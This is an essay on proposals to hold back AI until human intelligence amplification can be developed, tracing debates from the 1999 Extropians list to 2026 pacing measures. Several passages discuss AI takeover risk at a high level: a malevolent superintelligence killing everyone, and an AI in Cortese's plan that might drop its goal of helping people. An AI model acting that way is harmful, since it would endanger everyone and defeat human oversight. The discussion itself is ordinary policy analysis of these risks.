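Teams of people and computers could keep their advantage over computers alone for longer in other fields than in chess, which leaves little for the person to do. The rules of chess define winning, and the board never gets larger. In law or research, someone has to decide what is worth doing, and new problems appear when old ones are solved. People may keep that role, partly because the aims are theirs, even after machines have become better at the work itself.

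Competition therefore protects human involvement in a task only while the person improves the result.

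## The proposal to hold back AI until people have been amplified

Even if autonomous AI would arrive first without restrictions, governments could hold it back, use the time to amplify people, and let the amplified people decide whether and how to build a mind more capable than their own. This version of the safety argument depends on a delay, even if it doesn't require IA to be easier than AI. Vinge had ruled out a delay because he thought a ban would only give the lead to whoever ignored it.

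If ordinary researchers could make AI safe in thirty years, a thirty-year delay would be enough without amplification. Supporters of amplification therefore also have to claim that the problem is too hard for people as they are now, and that amplified people would solve it and use the solution well.

### The Extropians' debate of July and August 1999

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted AI as soon as possible, largely because he feared molecular nanotechnology. In March he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, in a message quoted by den Otter, another subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list. He expected "nanowar", a war fought with self-replicating molecular machines, before 2015 and, in about 2020, an AI that could improve itself to superhuman levels. He hoped the AI would arrive in time to prevent the worst.

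On 22 July den Otter called this approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He proposed working on uploading instead and, once it was ready, uploading everyone in the project at the same time. Two days later he explained that by uploading technology he meant the whole range of neural interfaces and enhancements, which would change the brain gradually, so his plan included IA. He thought uploading was probably harder than AI, so people should put extra effort into it and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines.

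Paul Hughes (1999) agreed in *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*. He wrote that he had been promoting IA over AI all along, but that he and den Otter seemed to be in the minority, and that the issue had alienated him from the movement more than any other. He complained that most people on the list worshipped Moravec and Minsky as heroes.

Yudkowsky replied within an hour that den Otter's suggestion was "bordering on the absurd". He gave a date for each technology and worked out how long den Otter would have to hold everything back until 2060, when ordinary people could upload. Den Otter answered that only the first wave of uploads mattered, so the wait would end in 2040.

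| Technology | Yudkowsky's date | Wait until 2060 | Wait until 2040 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nanotechnology | 2015 | 45 years | 25 years |
| Transhuman AI | 2020 | 40 years | 20 years |
| First uploading | 2040 | 20 years | None |

The plan to hold AI back for twenty years came from Yudkowsky's own dates. Den Otter called it "still very hard, but feasible". It was easier than the forty-year version partly because it left most people out. Den Otter said anyone serious about survival had to be in the first wave, and advised them to get rich.

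Yudkowsky's main objection was that waiting had its own dangers. He accepted that someone could slow AI down, even by shooting him, but wrote that "you can't steer a car by selectively shooting out the tires". He argued that a delay would leave more time for a nanotechnological war, and that an attack on him would also remove someone who worked on enhancing human intelligence. Den Otter thought the risk worth taking, because some people would probably survive any war, while a malevolent AI would kill everybody. He also pointed out that more than fifty years had passed without a nuclear war.

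Yudkowsky and den Otter also argued about the odds, though neither had evidence for his figures. Yudkowsky gave den Otter at best a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six people to upload, and said that even on an extremely pessimistic view AI had a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent. He concluded that AI was ten times the better bet, but he was comparing one man's chance of a place in a very small group with the chance of a good outcome for everyone. Den Otter replied that the group could as easily be 6,000. He put everyone's chances under his plan at better than 10 per cent, and those of the participants at up to 50 per cent.

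Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, also preferred augmentation. "I want to *become* something better," he wrote, though he wasn't sure anyone could change the relative pace of the two kinds of research. Den Otter told him they wouldn't know until they tried. In his clearest statement of the plan, he proposed starting experiments with strong AI only after people had become transhuman or posthuman.

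Yudkowsky said that he would have been "a big uploading fan" if he had expected uploading to come before AI. He did not oppose IA, which was a means of building AI in his own plan, and he told den Otter to distinguish it from uploading. He objected to slowing other people down so that a favoured technology could come first, and he thought a twenty-year gap was too large to close.

Den Otter then pointed out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's dates. Yudkowsky had predicted the first molecular assembler in about 2015 and almost everything Drexler ever wrote about within a year of it, yet he put uploading in 2040. Den Otter checked the Ralph Merkle article that Yudkowsky had cited for the 2040 date and said that it left out nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology might make uploading feasible in about 2020, at the same time as AI. This was a fair criticism of the dates, but such powerful nanotechnology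 would also have given AI researchers much better computers.

Neither the assemblers nor the war had arrived by late 2026. Yudkowsky was right that AI would be well ahead of uploading, but wrong about the danger that made waiting seem reckless. On this point den Otter's case looks better now than it did in 1999, though he too accepted that nanotechnology was coming.

### How Yudkowsky came to support a delay

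In 1999 Yudkowsky thought altruism was the default state of intelligence. He called the benevolence of a superintelligence a coin flip, and said it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. He would have trusted an AI over an uploaded person, or even himself, because human minds are messy and did not evolve to undergo major changes.

By 2008 he wanted an AI that was safe for people, but he still chose to work on AI because he doubted that powerful enhancement would arrive in time. In his 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he argued for shutting down advanced AI development. He wrote that researchers had needed more than sixty years to reach the AI of that time, that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it.

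In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, explains what the amplified people would be for. It compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who felt sure they were close to making gold and could not tell that feeling from real knowledge. Ordinary sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them. With superintelligence, researchers would have to know their design was safe before switching it on. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

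They chose Einstein because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. But he also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that failed. Greater intelligence might bring the self-knowledge they want, but his example does not show that it would.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect amplified researchers to win a race against AI companies. The researchers would need years or decades without competitors, so the plan has to begin with shutting those companies down. They say it is very uncertain whether amplification would work, but recommend it as the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that amplified people might reduce the danger even without solving the technical problem, by designing better treaties and institutions.

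This is close to the plan Yudkowsky had called absurd, with governments enforcing the delay. He still expects AI to come first if nobody intervenes, and still wants to use IA to help build AI eventually. His view of which kind of mind to trust has changed most. In 1999 he preferred a cleanly designed machine to a modified human, but he now thinks that developers grow AI systems without understanding them and that a modestly enhanced human at least starts with familiar motives.

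More and Yudkowsky debated again in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More warned about the risks of not using advanced AI, which might help prevent deaths from ageing. Yudkowsky, who supports some kinds of IA, doubted that people could stay safe by merging with AI or using it to enhance themselves.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for amplification

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, gave a fuller argument in November 2025 in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He asked whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. If it would not, more intelligence would fail to help only if the present level were exactly the best one, which seems unlikely. He said this was not a proof. One could also answer that a less intelligent humanity would have taken longer to invent AI.

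His stronger argument is that good results usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get useful power from it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra brainpower does more for people trying to achieve something good, especially when they get only one attempt.

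However, if building an unsafe AI takes less understanding than building a safe one, a world with more geniuses may also build the unsafe one first. The argument is much stronger if something prevents anyone from building AI until people have worked out how to make it safe. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is the top priority. In *New cause area*, a post from March 2026, he argued that people would still need a way out of the pause eventually, and that amplification could provide one.

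His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares ways of doing it. The table gives four of them.

| Method | Possible gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing genes before conception or birth | About 50 IQ points or more | Giving the cell the right chemical markings for healthy development, then waiting for the child to grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brains | At most 30 to 45 points, on an optimistic view | Getting the edits into enough cells without damaging DNA |
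| Implants that connect brain areas | Unknown | Over a million connections probably needed, against fewer than 10,000 in current implants |
| Transplanting new neurons | Unknown | Growing good neurons and getting the brain to use them |

The figure of 50 points is based on how much of the variation in measured IQ genetic scores explain, which is already more than 12 per cent. If a score explains a ninth of the variation, selecting for a score one standard deviation higher raises IQ by the square root of a ninth, or a third, of a standard deviation. Selecting for a score ten standard deviations higher would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, since each standard deviation of IQ is 15 points.

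For a child of average parents, that is less than half of the seven standard deviations Benson-Tilsen wants. Better genetic scores or unusually able parents would narrow the gap. The calculation also assumes that the scores stay accurate far outside the range of people whose genes researchers have studied, and nobody can test that before some of the children have grown up.

### Forty or fifty years

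Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, estimated how long the whole wait would be in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). He imagined a programme that creates enormous numbers of embryos, selects or edits them, and grows the best in artificial wombs. Scientists have grown eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans, and as far as he knew, no animal had developed from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. He allowed 15 to 30 years to develop the technology, at least another 20 for the children to grow up, and some time for them to do research, for a total of roughly 40 to 50 years.

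His programme is much larger than a research team would need. At about $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million children a year, about as many as are born in China. Producing a few thousand future researchers would not require artificial wombs, so a smaller programme could start sooner, but its children would take just as long to grow up.

Millidge also argued that making enhanced people safe would be harder than making AI safe. Engineers can read many of an AI's intermediate thoughts, pause it, return it to an earlier state and copy the version that behaves best, but they can do none of this to a person. An experiment on how genes affect character would take twenty years, and every child would be different. He thought that if neuroscience advanced far enough to remove these obstacles, people could probably use it to upload minds or build AI directly.

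This objection is strong against creating millions of people with IQs of 300, whom Millidge expected everyone else to depend on. It is weaker against a small number of modestly enhanced researchers, because parents and teachers have long experience of bringing up very clever children, though the researchers' power and possible value drift would still be concerns. Millidge conceded that the birth of the first group would give society 10 to 20 years' warning.

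### Two plans without a long halt

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) proposed amplifying people between successive generations of AI. Each time, before improving itself, the AI would have to raise human intelligence to about its own next level. It would design a test of whether people had reached that level and use biotechnology, nanotechnology or brain devices to get them there. No mind would then be superintelligent compared with any other.

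Cortese hoped this would avoid the need to give an AI goals that survive repeated self-modification. But the AI would continue to help people only if it kept the goal of helping them, so his plan still depends on such goals. He also considered it unethical to restrict an AI to values chosen by its makers, although a permanent duty to amplify humans is such a restriction.

The plan would also be slow. Cortese acknowledged that an AI can change itself by rewriting a file, while people need a physical procedure and might lose their sense of being the same person if it went too fast. If each round of human amplification took two years, ten rounds would take twenty years, so the plan would delay AI as den Otter's proposal would, but in stages. Cortese suggested that gradual uploading would let people change as easily as software. Until then, any developer who skipped the human amplification would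 get ahead.

Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta, oppose any halt. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they argue that companies should build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem to checking the results. Developers have made AI good at programming by measuring and training that skill, and Weston and Foerster propose doing the same for collaboration. They expect this approach to reach superintelligence sooner than AI working alone would, and more safely, because people could steer each step.

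Weston and Foerster's claim about speed is plausible for now, since METR found that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI helping researchers. Their claim about safety is harder to defend, because they expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas and expect their approach to end in a system that can improve itself. They want people to remain necessary to every kind of decision, but don't propose a way to keep them necessary once the AI decides better without them. The people in their plan would learn from working with AI, but their brains would not be enhanced, so they would probably fall behind sooner than the people in Cortese's plan.

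### Amplified people might build AI sooner

Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that people who worked on IA, or benefited from it, would tend to devote their lives to AI. He told den Otter that a breakthrough in enhancement would improve his own odds because "I'll have friends". Den Otter accepted that natural geniuses might share Yudkowsky's goals, but doubted that an ordinary person would adopt them by becoming more intelligent.

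Benson-Tilsen calls the objection valid, but answers that a society leading its cleverest people into dangerous research is a problem in itself, and that solving it may also need more brainpower. He also expects more intelligent researchers to see the danger more clearly. Someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a new disease, and a sufficiently able AI researcher might be alarmed in the same way. Warnings would also be harder to dismiss if they came from many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed.

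The young Yudkowsky's case weakens this reply. He thought there was about an even chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and he still tried to build one as fast as he could. Greater intelligence might correct a mistake about the danger, but it would not stop someone who is willing to take the risk or has other priorities.

A ban would give amplified people less opportunity to build AI, but they could make the ban harder to enforce. *Why a research ban?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that if better algorithms let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers, governments would need much more intrusive controls, and these would fail sooner. An amplified mathematician could discover such an algorithm while working on something else. The controls might therefore have to limit what amplified people could study. This would be hard on those whose parents had enhanced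 them to do research.

### Whether the delay could last

A delay that might hold for twenty years is much less likely to hold for fifty. The table shows the chance that the delay lasts, assuming a fixed chance each year that someone builds the forbidden AI.

| Chance of failure each year | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 40 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 61% |
| 2% | 67% | 45% | 36% |
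| 5% | 36% | 13% | 8% |

The real risk would vary over time. Inspectors might improve with practice, but computers would become cheaper and governments would change. Yudkowsky's answer is a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. According to Mindplex, he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. The treaty answers Vinge's objection that a ban gives others the lead, but only as long as the two strongest countries keep to it.

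The table also supports one of Benson-Tilsen's arguments. He wrote that finding a way out in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk by about a percentage point. If the delay has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, finishing ten years early raises the chance that the delay lasts long enough from 36.4 to 44.6 per cent, about eight points. His smaller figure is reasonable because there may never be a delay, and the amplified people may not succeed.

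He has also argued that AI may take long enough to arrive for amplification to work first. In *FAQ*, answering the objection that AI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, he wrote that nobody should be very confident of general AI within a decade or two. When a reader commented on *HIA and X-risk part 2* that amplification was clearly much slower than superintelligence, he replied that implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than genetic methods. AI's progress during 2026 makes it risky to rely on AI taking a long time without being held back, and the faster amplification methods have the least certain benefits.

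### Amplification might need AI

Modern brain interfaces already depend on AI algorithms to interpret the brain data they collect, as Erler and Müller (2025) note in *AI as IA*. Researchers would also want AI to find useful genes and predict the effects of editing them. A halt that covered all of this work would slow the amplification it was meant to make time for.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that carefully targeted biotechnology AI might help. In 2023 Yudkowsky had suggested exempting systems that work only on biology and are not trained on internet text. A program that turns brain signals into words seems safe enough to exempt, but a system that could plan and run a research programme in human genetics would need many of the abilities the ban was meant to prevent. An exemption would also keep large computers running and skilled AI engineers employed, and both could be moved to other uses.

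Uploading is the worst case for this proposal. Benson-Tilsen warns that even partial success in simulating a brain could be a major advance towards AI, so den Otter's plan to stop AI while researchers developed uploading might have led to AI anyway.

### The pacing measures of 2026

The measures that AI companies and their critics discussed in 2026 would last much less than forty years. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. He opposes a general pause.

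Pachocki's proposal sets no fixed timetable, because companies would cross each limit once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In principle that could take decades. But he meant for ordinary researchers to meet the conditions with the help of existing tools, and a company that met them in six months could carry on.

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes much further. In Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast about the plan, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent making AI safe. Meanwhile, AI keeps changing the economy, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work. People would have more time before superintelligence, but they would be working beside machines already better at most jobs.

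None of these proposals sets the time aside for amplifying people, and even the longest is too short for the genetic methods. A child conceived at the end of 2026 would be thirteen at the end of 2040. An agreement that lasted until then could be renewed, and rival governments would have shown that they can check each other's AI work, which is the part of the plan Vinge thought impossible. Without a renewal, amplification would have to work on adults, and Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for editing adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations.
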